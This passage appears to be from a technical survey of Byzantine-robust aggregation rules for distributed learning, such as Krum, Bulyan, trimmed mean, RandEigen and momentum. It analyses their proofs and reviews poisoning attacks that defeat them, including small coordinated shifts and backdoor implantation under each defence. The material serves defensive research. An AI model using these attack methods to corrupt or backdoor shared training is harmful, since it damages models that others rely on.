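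A condition in the median theorem is much harder to meet. It requires

α + √( d · log(…) / (n(1 − α)) ) + 0.4748·S/√N ≤ ½ − ε

where S bounds the skewness and the logarithm again involves the amount of data. Even if the logarithm were only 1, there would have to be more than four participants per parameter. A logistic regression that sorts 28 × 28-pixel digits into ten classes has 7,840 weights, so the theorem would need over 31,000 participants.

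The geometric median works on whole updates and is the point y with the smallest sum of distances to them, ‖y − v₁‖ + … + ‖y − vₙ‖. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the plain average, which distant updates pull harder than near ones. Without the squares, every update pulls with the same force. If y moved far from the honest updates, all n − f of them would pull it back in nearly the same direction, and the f Byzantine updates could not outweigh them while f < n/2. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) uses a precise bound: if all honest updates lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within r · (2n − 2f)/(n − 2f) of it. For seven participants, this is about 3.3r with f = 2 and 8r with f = 3.

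No general formula gives the geometric median exactly, but algorithms approximate it in time nearly proportional to nd. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) uses the geometric median under the same condition, that most participants are honest. Training then converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), the server divides the participants into batches, averages within each, and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. Larger batches reduce noise, but one Byzantine participant can corrupt a whole batch. If a hundred participants are divided into twenty batches, ten Byzantine participants can corrupt half the batches. Choosing the number of batches therefore implicitly sets a limit on how many Byzantine participants the method can tolerate.

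The robustness coefficient κ puts the rules on one scale. Allouah and colleagues proved the upper bounds from which these figures follow.

| Upper bound on κ | n = 7, f = 2 | n = 20, f = 4 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = f | 6.7 | 2.7 | 0.84 |
| Either median | 11.1 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Minimum for any rule | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.125 |

The trimmed mean's bound on κ is 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², which goes to zero as the Byzantine share does. For both medians, the bound is 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)², which never falls below 4. In the last column, the trimmed mean is provably better than Krum, whose κ is at least 1.20 there. These bounds don't depend on d, but as with V, κ measures the error relative to the variance summed over all parameters.

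### Experiments

Yin and colleagues divided the MNIST training images at random among the participants. In the first two settings below, Byzantine participants replaced each label y with 9 − y and otherwise computed their gradients normally. This produces misleading updates of moderate size. In the third setting, each participant trained a model on its own data, with the Byzantine participant using random labels, and the server then combined the weights once. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

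| | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 Byzantine | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, combined once, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not reported |

Both rules recover most of the loss, although the median theorem does not cover a model of this size with 40 participants. The test was easy, however, because at most a tenth of the participants were Byzantine, they did not try to exploit the rule, and the trimmed fraction equalled the true Byzantine fraction. More recently, *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) trimmed 30% at each end and raised the Byzantine share from 0 to 35%. Plain averaging also stayed near its normal accuracy up to a Byzantine share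 of about 20%, so results below that level provide little evidence about the benefit of trimming.

Xie and colleagues tested a harsher attack on MNIST, in which six of the 20 participants sent the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. They report that the trimmed mean and both medians converged to bad solutions, while Multi-Krum came close to its normal performance.

Trimming removes values that large, so the damage to the trimmed mean probably comes from the honest values it discards. With f̂ = 6, the server removes the six false values at one end of the list and six honest values at the other, leaving the eight honest values closest to the false ones. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the average of these eight is about 0.65 standard deviations from the honest mean, shifted toward the false values. Each participant used batches of only 32 examples, and where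 the noise in a parameter exceeds its gradient, such a shift can reverse the sign. Xie and colleagues attribute the weak result to larger variance, but this bias would persist over many rounds.

They still recommend the trimmed mean for most uses, because an attacker would rarely know every honest gradient. For the worst case they propose Phocas, which averages the n − f̂ values of each parameter closest to its trimmed mean. In the seven-number example, Phocas keeps all five honest values and returns 1.0. It performed as well under this attack as it did without one, although its proven error bound is more than six times that of the trimmed mean.

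### When different participants are corrupted in different parameters

Xie and colleagues proposed a broader threat model in both papers. The updates can be arranged in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each parameter. In the usual model, all false entries lie in the same f rows. In the broader model, each column may contain up to f false entries, in any rows. Faulty communication links or network interfaces on the server's side could cause this by altering individual numbers in transit.

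Every participant's update may then be partly false. Suppose there are seven participants and seven parameters, and an attacker replaces the first participant's first entry, the second participant's second entry and so on with huge negative numbers. Each parameter has only one false value, but every update contains one. Krum and any other rule that selects a single update fail, because they have to return one of these corrupted updates. The geometric median's guarantee doesn't apply either, since it requires most updates to be entirely honest.

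The trimmed mean's honest-range guarantee holds even when false values in different columns come from different participants, because the proof treats each column separately. It requires only that no column contain more than f̂ false values. The coordinate-wise median likewise needs an honest majority in each column.

Xie and colleagues tested this by flipping four bits in one of the 20 values received for each of the first 1,000 parameters. The trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Phocas withstood the errors, while Krum and Multi-Krum ended at bad solutions whatever number of Byzantine participants the experimenters assumed. In another test, 20 servers each held a share of the parameters, and an attacker multiplied values arriving at one of them by −10²⁰, each with a probability of 0.05%. If that server held 10,000 parameters, fewer than one update in a hundred would arrive there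 intact. But a trimmed mean with f̂ = 8 fails only if at least nine of the 20 values for a parameter are false, and the chance of that for a given parameter is about 3 in 10²⁵. The trimmed mean again withstood the attack, and training was only slightly slower than with plain averaging and no attack. Because the trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, each server can also aggregate its own parameters without communicating with the others.

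## Bulyan: filtering twice, at the price of more honest participants

Bulyan is an aggregation rule that first selects whole updates with a rule such as Krum and then filters their values one parameter at a time. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) proposed it in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* after finding a weakness in rules that compare whole updates by distance. In a large model, an update can be badly wrong in one parameter and still be as close to the honest updates as they are to one another.

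### How one bad parameter hides among many

The squared distance between two updates is the sum of their squared differences over all parameters. Honest updates differ slightly in every parameter because of sampling noise, and these differences add up. If a model has 10,000 parameters and two honest updates differ by about 0.1 in each, their squared distance is about 100 and their distance is about 10.

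An attacker now takes the honest mean and adds 5 to a single parameter. The honest mean has almost no noise, so its squared distance from any honest update is about 50. The added error raises this to 75, a distance of about 8.7. The false update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, even though one of its parameters is wrong by fifty times the normal difference.

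Let δ be the typical difference between two honest values of the same parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the attacker can add up to about δ√(d/2) to one parameter before minimum diameter averaging rejects the update. Krum allows a larger change because colluders can send identical updates, which count as neighbours at distance zero. With 2f + 3 participants, the fewest that Krum allows, f − 1 of a false update's f + 1 nearest neighbours are copies of itself, so only two distances to honest updates enter its score. The limit then rises to about δ√(fd/2), which is 3,000δ with a million parameters and 18 colluders. The estimates are rough because they assume normally distributed noise and very large d, but the growth with √d follows from summing squared differences over all d parameters.

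This doesn't contradict the proofs that training with Krum converges. They concern the size of the gradient, and a neural network's loss has many flat places where the gradient is small but the model is still poor. Small errors spread over all parameters do little harm to training, but one huge error, multiplied by the learning rate, can push the weights into a region that ordinary training rarely reaches.

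### The attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In every round, the Byzantine participants waited for the honest gradients, estimated the largest error the rule would accept, and all sent the same false update. The tests covered Krum, minimum diameter averaging and the medoid, the received update with the smallest sum of distances to the others.

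| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 80,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Participants, Krum and medoid | 30 honest, 27 Byzantine | 21 honest, 18 Byzantine |
| Participants, minimum diameter | 6 honest, 5 Byzantine | 6 honest, 5 Byzantine |
| Duration of attack | first 50 of 1,000 rounds | all 1,000 rounds |
| Krum | no recovery after the attack | 33% loss of accuracy |
| Medoid | no recovery after the attack | no useful model |
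| Minimum diameter | useful model | accuracy preserved |

On MNIST, 50 rounds of attack were enough to spoil the next 950 rounds of training. Minimum diameter averaging did better, but its participants also used batches of 256 images, compared with 83 on MNIST and 128 on CIFAR-10 for the other two rules. Larger batches reduce the noise, which limits what the attacker can do. All three rules failed on CIFAR-10 when the initial learning rate was 0.5 instead of 0.1.

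Measuring distance differently doesn't solve the problem. If the server uses only the largest difference in any parameter, a single bad value stands out, but the attacker can still shift every parameter by the permitted amount. All three rules failed against this version of the attack on MNIST. The experiments did not include the trimmed mean, which would remove a single huge error.

### Bulyan's two stages

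Bareilles and colleagues class Bulyan as a meta-aggregation rule, one that works on top of another rule. With Krum as the underlying rule, and f as the assumed maximum, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It runs Krum on the updates, moves the winner to a separate list, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the list contains n − 2f of them.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the n − 2f selected values, keeps the n − 4f values closest to that median, and averages them.

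Suppose there are seven participants and f = 1. Six are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, and the seventh sends 10. If ties go to the participant listed first, Krum selects 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.8, in that order. The median of these five values is 1.0, and the three values closest to it are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Bulyan returns their mean, which is about 0.97. The mean of the six honest values is 1.1.

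The last selection in this example was arbitrary. With three updates left, Krum's formula of "number of updates minus f minus 2" gives zero neighbours, so every score is zero and the tie goes to the participant with the lowest number. If that had been the Byzantine participant, the list would have contained 10 instead of 0.8, but the second stage would still have kept 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 and returned 0.97.

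### Why Bulyan needs 4f + 3 participants

Krum requires at least 2f + 3 updates each time it runs. The second stage requires at least 2f + 1 selected updates, so that honest values outnumber false ones even if all f false updates have been selected. Before the last of these selections, the server has removed 2f updates and must still have 2f + 3 left, so it needs at least 4f + 3 updates at the start.

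El Mhamdi and colleagues say that this number ensures enough updates for every run of Krum. However, their procedure selects n − 2f updates, which leaves too few for the last two runs. The 2019 version of the method selects only n − 2f − 2, which satisfies both requirements.

With seven participants, Bulyan tolerates one Byzantine participant, while Krum tolerates two and the trimmed mean three. Bulyan needs eleven participants to tolerate two Byzantine ones. With a hundred participants, it tolerates at most 24, half as many as Krum, and at that limit it averages only four values per parameter.

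### How much room the attacker keeps

For each parameter, the second stage discards the 2f selected values farthest from the median. If it keeps a false value, at most f − 1 of the discarded values can be false, so some honest value is at least as far from the median as the false one. The median is within the range of the honest values because most of the selected values are honest. Any false value that remains is therefore off by an amount comparable to the spread of the honest values for that parameter, however many parameters the model has.

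The printed proof includes a slightly stronger claim, that every surviving value lies between two honest ones, which isn't always true. If the selected values are 0, 0, 1, 1 and a false 1.4, the median is 1 and the second stage keeps 1, 1 and 1.4. Their average is 1.13, outside the honest range. The trimmed mean would discard the 1.4.

El Mhamdi and colleagues state that, in each parameter, Bulyan's output differs from any honest update by an expected amount of order √(V/d), where V is again the total variance of an honest update. They describe this as reducing the attacker's room from order √d to order 1/√d. These two rates are measured differently, however, because the second holds V fixed as d grows. If each parameter instead has a fixed amount of noise, V grows in proportion to d and √(V/d) stays constant. The bound also assumes that noise is spread evenly across parameters, and a parameter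 with much more noise than the others gives the attacker more room.

Errors of size √(V/d) in all d parameters still add up to a distance of √V. Bulyan thus prevents one large error but not many small ones in the same direction, which the attacks in the next section use.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also claim that Bulyan inherits (α, f)-Byzantine resilience from the rule it uses, so that its average output points roughly along the true gradient. In their proof, they treat the output as an average of n − 4f whole updates. But the second stage, like the trimmed mean, can keep different participants' values for different parameters. The resulting mixture can lose the direction that the whole updates share, so the claim needs a further argument.

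### Results and costs

El Mhamdi and colleagues compared Bulyan with Krum and the medoid using 30 honest and nine Byzantine participants, the total of 39 that 4f + 3 requires when f is nine. On MNIST with an initial learning rate of 1, Krum and the medoid still failed, although the Byzantine share had fallen from almost half to less than a quarter. At a rate of 0.2, they withstood the attack but trained slowly. Bulyan reached the same accuracy as an average of the honest updates alone, and on CIFAR-10 it was the only one of the three rules unaffected by the attack.

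The double filtering adds little computation. Repeating Krum from scratch would multiply the computation by n − 2f, but the distances between updates don't change when the server removes one, so it can compute them once and reuse them. The total computation is of order n²d, as for Krum, and finding the medians adds only a term of order nd.

Bulyan's larger drawback is that it discards information. With 39 participants and f = 9, it averages three values per parameter, while plain averaging uses all 39. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the effect with all 39 participants honest and f still set to 9. With small batches, Bulyan's accuracy after a fixed number of rounds was well below that of averaging. The gap became small at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

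### Multi-Bulyan

*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) tries to recover some of this speed by replacing Krum with Multi-Krum. Each time the server selects a winner, it also stores the average of the updates with the lowest scores. For each parameter, the second stage computes the median of the winners, then averages the stored averages closest to it. With 39 participants and f = 9, each stored average combines between 10 and 28 updates.

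El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim that, when no participant is Byzantine, Multi-Bulyan trains at (n − 2f − 2)/n of the speed of averaging, measured in rounds. This is 78% for n = 100 and f = 10, and 49% for n = 39 and f = 9. The claim assumes that the number of rounds needed falls in proportion to the number of gradients averaged, which is plausible only while noise is what slows training.

The tests of Multi-Bulyan's accuracy and speed involved no attack. The accuracy test used eleven honest participants, f = 2 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Over 3,000 rounds, with batches of 5 to 50 images, Multi-Bulyan reached almost the same best accuracy as averaging, while the coordinate-wise median did visibly worse. On a graphics processor, Multi-Bulyan also aggregated faster than a standard implementation of the median for up to 15 participants with ten million parameters, although the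 computation it needs grows with n².

Multi-Bulyan's robustness is less certain than its speed. A false update that never wins stays in the list and may enter one stored average after another. The median of the winners would then be sound, but all the averages near it could contain part of the same large error. The 2019 proof reuses the bound for Bulyan, whose second stage handles individual updates, and does not cover this case. It also relies on the earlier proof for Multi-Krum, which has the weak step described above.

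El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that ordinary convergence guarantees may be enough against attackers with limited resources. They estimate that finding the most harmful acceptable update would take about 10²⁰ operations per round with a hundred participants and a billion parameters. But the 2018 attack requires only a rough value for one number, the size of the error, and testing one guess against Krum takes about 10¹³ operations. The attacker may not need to see the honest updates either, because according to the 2018 paper it can use its own unbiased gradient estimate in place of their mean.

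### Filtering along directions of high variance

Another family of rules looks for a direction in which the updates are unusually spread out. Suppose a tenth of the updates are false and the attacker wants to move the average in some direction by one standard deviation of the honest updates. The false updates must then lie about ten standard deviations out, which raises the variance in that direction about tenfold. A large shift is therefore detectable even if the attacker spreads it over millions of parameters.

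The basic filter computes the direction of greatest variance and measures how far each update lies from the average along it. It removes each update with a probability proportional to this distance, scaled so that the furthest update is always removed. Because the attacker may have placed updates along several directions, the filter then recomputes the direction and repeats the process until the greatest variance falls below a threshold. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) point out two obstacles: the threshold requires knowledge of the honest variance, and finding the direction takes at least on the order of d² operations.

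Their own version, RandEigen, compresses each update with a random projection that approximately preserves distances. For a model with about 260,000 parameters, this reduces each update to roughly 1,250 numbers before the search for the direction of greatest variance. RandEigen stops when the greatest variance hardly changes between iterations, so it needs no threshold based on clean data. Its running time is nearly proportional to nd, but it still needs an assumed share of Byzantine participants.

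Lee and colleagues prove that the expected distance between RandEigen's output and the honest mean is at most

√20 · (2n/f + 2) · √(largest variance of the honest updates in any one direction)

The factor does not contain d, but the proof covers only Byzantine shares up to one twelfth, which allows eight participants in a hundred but excludes one in seven. The factor also grows as f shrinks: with a hundred participants, it rises from about 121 when f is eight to over 900 when f is one.

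RandEigen's guarantee is weaker than the trimmed mean's for moderate numbers of participants. The n − f honest updates of one round can vary in at most n − f − 1 independent directions, so their total variance is at most n − f − 1 times the largest variance in one direction. With a hundred participants and f = 8, the trimmed mean's bound on κ limits its error to about 7.5 times the square root of that largest variance, compared with 121 times for RandEigen. If the Byzantine share stays at 8%, RandEigen's bound is smaller only above about 25,000 participants. These are proven upper limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

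Another filter, which *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) calls CAF, works for any f below n/2 and assumes nothing about how the honest updates are distributed. It gives every update a weight of 1, then repeatedly finds the direction in which the weighted updates vary most and lowers the weights of those that contribute most to that variance. When the weights add up to less than n − 2f, it returns the weighted average from the iteration where this largest variance was smallest. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a squared error of order f/(n − 2f) times the honest updates' largest variance in any one direction. According to the paper, this can improve on bounds based on total variance by a factor of up to √d if the variance is nearly equal in all directions. Within a single round, such equal variance would require more honest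 participants than parameters.

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen beyond the range of their proof, with 20 Byzantine participants out of 100, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Aggregation took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per round, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for two earlier filters and less than 0.01 seconds for plain averaging. Without an attack, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. RandEigen remained effective with up to about 33% Byzantine participants.

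The largest difference appeared under HiDRA, an attack designed to defeat the earlier filters. To save memory, those filters process a thousand parameters at a time, and they use fixed thresholds that the attacker can stay just below. Accuracy on MNIST fell to about 10% with those filters but was 93.4% with RandEigen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this implementation of HiDRA was fitted too closely to the fixed thresholds, so the result doesn't show how well RandEigen would resist an attack designed for its own stopping check. They also leave open whether an attacker could succeed without moving the average much in any one round.

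## Small coordinated errors that pass the filter

The rules described so far guard against false updates that stand out, either as whole vectors or in a single parameter. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that colluders can do serious damage without standing out. Honest updates normally differ from one another, so an attacker who controls several participants can have them all send the same slightly wrong update within that spread, with the error in the same direction every round.

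### Inside the honest spread

Suppose both Byzantine participants in the seven-number example send 0.8, the same value as the lowest honest update. The aggregator cannot distinguish them from the honest participant who sent 0.8 using this round's numbers alone. The mean of the honest updates is still 1.0.

| Rule, with f̂ = 2 | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.90 | 0.10 |
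| Coordinate-wise median | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Krum | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The plain average comes closest, and Krum does worst. Krum selects an update from the tightest group, which is now the three updates at 0.8, with a score of 0.01 against 0.03 for the next best update. The trimmed mean discards two of the 0.8s, but it also discards a 1.0 and the 1.3, which had balanced the low honest values. Both rules remove honest updates that would have diluted the error.

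The average does better than the trimmed mean here only because the colluders chose a modest number. A more extreme number could move the average any distance, but the trimmed mean would never fall below 0.90.

An error of 0.1 in one round is harmless. Honest noise is of similar size, but it changes sign from round to round and partly cancels. If the updates kept this pattern for 100 rounds, the random errors of the honest mean, typically 0.075 each, would add up to about 0.75, while a constant error of 0.1 would add up to 10. On a loss that curves upwards, the true gradient grows as the weights drift away from the minimum, until it offsets the constant error and training settles at the wrong point. When participants hold different kinds of data, their honest updates differ even more, so colluders can add larger errors that still pass the filter.

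### Accuracy losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 participants, using the same kinds of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as El Mhamdi and colleagues. On MNIST, 24% of the participants colluded and shifted every parameter by 1.5 standard deviations of the honest values. On CIFAR-10, 20% colluded and the shift was one standard deviation. Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean are meant to withstand dishonest shares of this size.

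The CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. It could not have lost 66 percentage points, so the losses in the table must be relative to that figure. The last column converts them.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left, approx. |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (variant) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The order was the same on MNIST. Krum lost the most accuracy because it returned the false update itself as its output. On CIFAR-10 it lost 33% of its accuracy even when only 5% of the participants colluded. Bulyan's first stage weakened its second by raising the proportion of false updates. With twelve colluders, the first stage selects 27 of the 51 updates, and if all twelve false ones are among them, the colluders' share rises from 24% to 44%.

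The test used a variant of the trimmed mean that applies Bulyan's second stage directly to all 51 updates. If honest values follow a bell curve and ten of the 51 participants collude to shift their values by one standard deviation, this variant moves by about half a standard deviation, the ordinary trimmed mean by about 0.3 and the plain average by 0.2. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every participant's parameters by half a standard deviation, with no defence in place, this network's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 28.4%. MNIST accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 89.0%, probably because honest participants agree more closely on an easier task.

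Colluders can estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates without seeing them, by first computing their own updates honestly. With twelve colluders, the estimated mean of a parameter is typically off by about 0.29 standard deviations, which is small compared with a shift of 1.5 standard deviations.

Small errors that pass the filter can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model, such as assigning a fixed label to any image with a bright square in one corner. Baruch and colleagues had 24% of the participants train in a backdoor while keeping their weights close to the honest ones. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked in 81% of cases under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52% and 56% under the three defences, a loss that the operator of a new model might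 not notice. However, a stronger version of the attack on MNIST worked every time under plain averaging.

These results don't justify returning to the plain average. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could have one colluder send a huge update, which would wreck an average, and the rest send the small error.

In the published version of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch and colleagues report that fewer than 25% of participants could halve the accuracy of models trained on the image sets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The NeurIPS reviews were mixed. One reviewer asked whether it was nearly a tautology that defences fail outside their assumptions, and wanted a proper analysis of the assumption at fault, the limit on the variance among honest updates. Another called the experiments oversimplified, with three models on small data sets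 and one fixed set-up, and noted the lack of a test of DRACO, a defence in which several participants compute the same gradients so that the server can correct errors. DRACO makes no assumption about the size of a false update, but the server must control who computes what, which it cannot do when data must stay with their owners. A third reviewer could not tell whether the twelve colluders in the experiments had used the honest participants' data.

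### Reversing the direction of a step

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Fall of Empires* that a gradient descent step lowers the loss only if the inner product of the aggregation rule's output and the true gradient is positive. A bound on the distance between the two doesn't ensure this once the true gradient is shorter than the bound, and the gradient shrinks as training succeeds.

Subtracting 0.92 from each of the seven numbers simulates training that has brought the honest mean down from 1.0 to 0.08 while the noise stayed the same. The honest participants now send −0.12, −0.02, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.38, and both colluders send −0.12. Every output also falls by 0.92. The trimmed mean returns −0.02 and Krum returns −0.12, so both rules move the weight the wrong way. The plain average returns 0.02, which still moves the weight the right way, but too slowly.

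Xie and colleagues proved that false updates can turn the coordinate-wise median's average output against the gradient if every entry of the gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), where σ is a lower limit on the noise in each parameter. Their proof covers the hardest case, where honest participants outnumber Byzantine ones by one. With n = 25 participants, f = 12 of them Byzantine, the threshold is 0.29σ. If training converges while some sampling noise remains, the gradient's entries will eventually fall below the threshold.

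The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 participants, with 12 Byzantine participants against the median and 11 against Krum, the most that each rule allows. The colluders all sent the honest mean multiplied by a negative number. The median failed under both multipliers tested, −0.1 and −10. Krum withstood a multiplier of −10 but failed when the multiplier was close to zero, because the false updates were then near enough to the honest ones for Krum to select one.

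This explains why earlier tests had looked reassuring. In Blanchard and colleagues' experiments, the attacker also sent the gradient reversed, but made it very long, which lets Krum reject it. Yin and colleagues had Byzantine participants swap labels, which probably scatters false values on both sides of the honest ones, so the errors partly cancel out.

Later attacks do not fix the size of the error in advance. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that includes optimised versions of both attacks. In each round, the simulated attacker tries a range of sizes against the server's actual rule and uses the one that moves the output furthest from the honest mean. In the original seven-number example, this search would not improve on 0.8, because no number that both colluders might send moves Krum by more than 0.2 or the trimmed mean by more than 0.1.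 With thousands of parameters and a different rule, the best size is harder to guess, and a defence that survives one fixed size may fail at another.

### What the attacks refute

These results show that training can lose accuracy even if the server filters out outliers and knows the number of Byzantine participants, contrary to what the early papers had made plausible. In the CIFAR-10 test, the number of colluders was below every rule's limit, but the model still lost nearly half its accuracy or more under each defence.

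The bounds on the error in a single round still hold. Xie and colleagues state explicitly that they don't dispute the earlier theorems, only the claim that bounded distance is enough to make training safe. In the example with two false 0.8s, the trimmed mean's squared error is 0.36 times the honest variance and Krum's is 1.43 times, while the proven limits on κ for seven participants are 6.7 and 9.7. Both errors are within those limits, but the limits allow too much error when it recurs in the same direction every round.

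The guarantee for the whole of training that Allouah and colleagues derived from κ also holds, but it covers participants who compute gradients on all their data. The participants in these experiments used small batches, and the resulting noise hides the attack. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, cites a study in which several Byzantine-resilient defences did little against false model updates. It also warns that the theoretical guarantees may rest on assumptions that learning problems often don't meet.

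Differences among honest updates can make some of the rules fail even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. They shuffled the images among 16 honest participants, who computed each gradient on a single image. About three quarters of the updates in a round then came from the two most common classes, and the rest looked like outliers. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median never exceeded 75% accuracy, the share of those two classes in the data. The trimmed mean was not limited in this way because it averages many values, including some from the rare classes.

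### The limit on rules without memory

All the rules above start afresh each round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this alone prevents them from reaching arbitrary accuracy. Their theorem covers every procedure whose result stays the same if the updates within each round change hands, so that it doesn't matter who sent which. For a Byzantine share δ = f/n, there is a strongly convex problem on which any such procedure still has, after t rounds,

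average excess loss ≥ c · δσ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient, μ is the least curvature of the loss and c is a constant. The number of rounds does not appear on the right-hand side, so training longer doesn't lower the floor. Doubling the batch size halves σ² and with it the floor.

In a simplified case, suppose a hundred participants are all honest, but noise makes each send 1 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is 0.05. In a second situation, ninety honest participants always send 0, so the true gradient is 0, and ten Byzantine participants together send as many 1s as chance would have produced in the first situation. That number is usually about five, and it exceeds ten, the most they can send, in only about one round in a hundred. A server that ignores who sent what receives practically the same numbers in both situations, so it must give practically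 the same answer. Because the true gradients differ by 0.05, that answer is off by at least about 0.025 in one of the situations, every round.

A server that tracks who sent each value can tell the two situations apart. After a hundred rounds, each participant in the first has sent about five 1s. In the second, ninety participants have sent none and the other ten have sent about fifty each.

Storing past outputs is not enough, because they carry no information about individual participants. The theorem therefore also applies to a server that uses one of these rules and then smooths its outputs over time. It assumes a fairly large group, with at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine participants. With a natural logarithm and t = 1,000 rounds, the minimum is 32, so the theorem does not cover groups as small as the one in the running example.

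An algorithm with memory can avoid the error floor only if the Byzantine participants stay the same. If a different set could misbehave each round, as Xie and colleagues allow in their model, the floor would apply to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues consider a fixed set a reasonable assumption, and suggest registering participants beforehand so that an attacker cannot keep taking new identities.

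### Averaging each participant's updates over time

The simplest way to use history is momentum, a running average that many training methods already maintain to smooth their steps. Here each participant i keeps its own average and sends that to the server in place of its latest gradient g:

new mᵢ = β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ

The coefficient β lies between 0 and 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. The server applies its usual rule to the vectors mᵢ and stores nothing extra.

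Averaging over rounds shrinks honest noise, which is independent from round to round, but not a push that always goes in the same direction. If the true gradient changes slowly, the variance of an honest participant's average settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient. The standard deviation therefore falls to 23% of a single gradient's for β = 0.9 and to 7% for β = 0.99.

With β = 0.99 and the same pattern of noise, the five honest participants in the example would send about 0.986, 0.993, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.021. If the colluders still sent 0.8, their value would be about 17 standard deviations from the honest mean, and Krum would return 0.993. For Krum to select their value again, they would have to raise it to 0.986, which would cut the error they cause from 0.2 to 0.014.

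Momentum introduces a delay, because older gradients were computed at older weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a larger momentum coefficient β brings honest participants' vectors closer together but moves their average further from the current gradient. To balance these effects, their proof sets β = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the learning rate and L limits how fast the gradient can change. A smaller learning rate therefore gives past gradients more weight, and the error that colluders can cause shrinks towards zero as training gets longer.

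The error floor disappears as a result. For suitable rules, Karimireddy and colleagues bound the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, by a quantity of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

Running four times as many rounds halves this bound. With a hundred participants, the inner bracket is 0.01 if none are Byzantine and 0.11 if ten are, so reaching the same bound with ten Byzantine participants takes eleven times as many rounds. Recruiting more participants reduces only the 1/n term. These comparisons ignore constants, which can be very large. The paper's own rule, centred clipping, shortens distant updates instead of discarding them, and its proof has a factor of 4,000 and requires δ to be at most 0.1.

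Farhadkhani and colleagues proved convergence for any f below n/2 with six rules, including the trimmed mean, both medians and their variant of Krum. When very few participants are Byzantine, the bounds for the trimmed mean and minimum diameter averaging shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as they do for plain averaging. The bounds for Krum and the medians grow in proportion to √n. They attribute this growth to these rules having no averaging step.

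In their experiments, 5 of 15 participants were Byzantine on MNIST and 5 of 25 on CIFAR-10. They ran four attacks, including the two from 2019. Without momentum, the small coordinated error could badly damage training under the same six rules. With momentum at β = 0.99, these rules consistently came close to the accuracy of averaging without an attack. Momentum alone was not enough, since a rule that filters updates by their length did as badly on CIFAR-10 with momentum as without it. Centred clipping gave erratic results. Setting β = 0.99 helped it against the small coordinated error but made it much worse against swapped labels, while β = 0.9 could give good results.

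Karimireddy and colleagues also found that momentum generally helped in tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants and batches of 32 images. Centred clipping did best in nearly all of these tests, so the two groups disagree about that rule. Both groups used only small image data sets.

Karimireddy and colleagues later refined the averaging by adding a correction for the delay, called momentum-based variance reduction. They proved that the bound then falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), so halving it takes 2.8 times as many rounds instead of four. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies the running average twice and combines it with variance reduction and compressed messages. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies the idea to Muon, a training method that orthogonalises the momentum before each step. The server still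 combines the participants' momenta with a robust rule first.

### Benchmarks and synthetic updates

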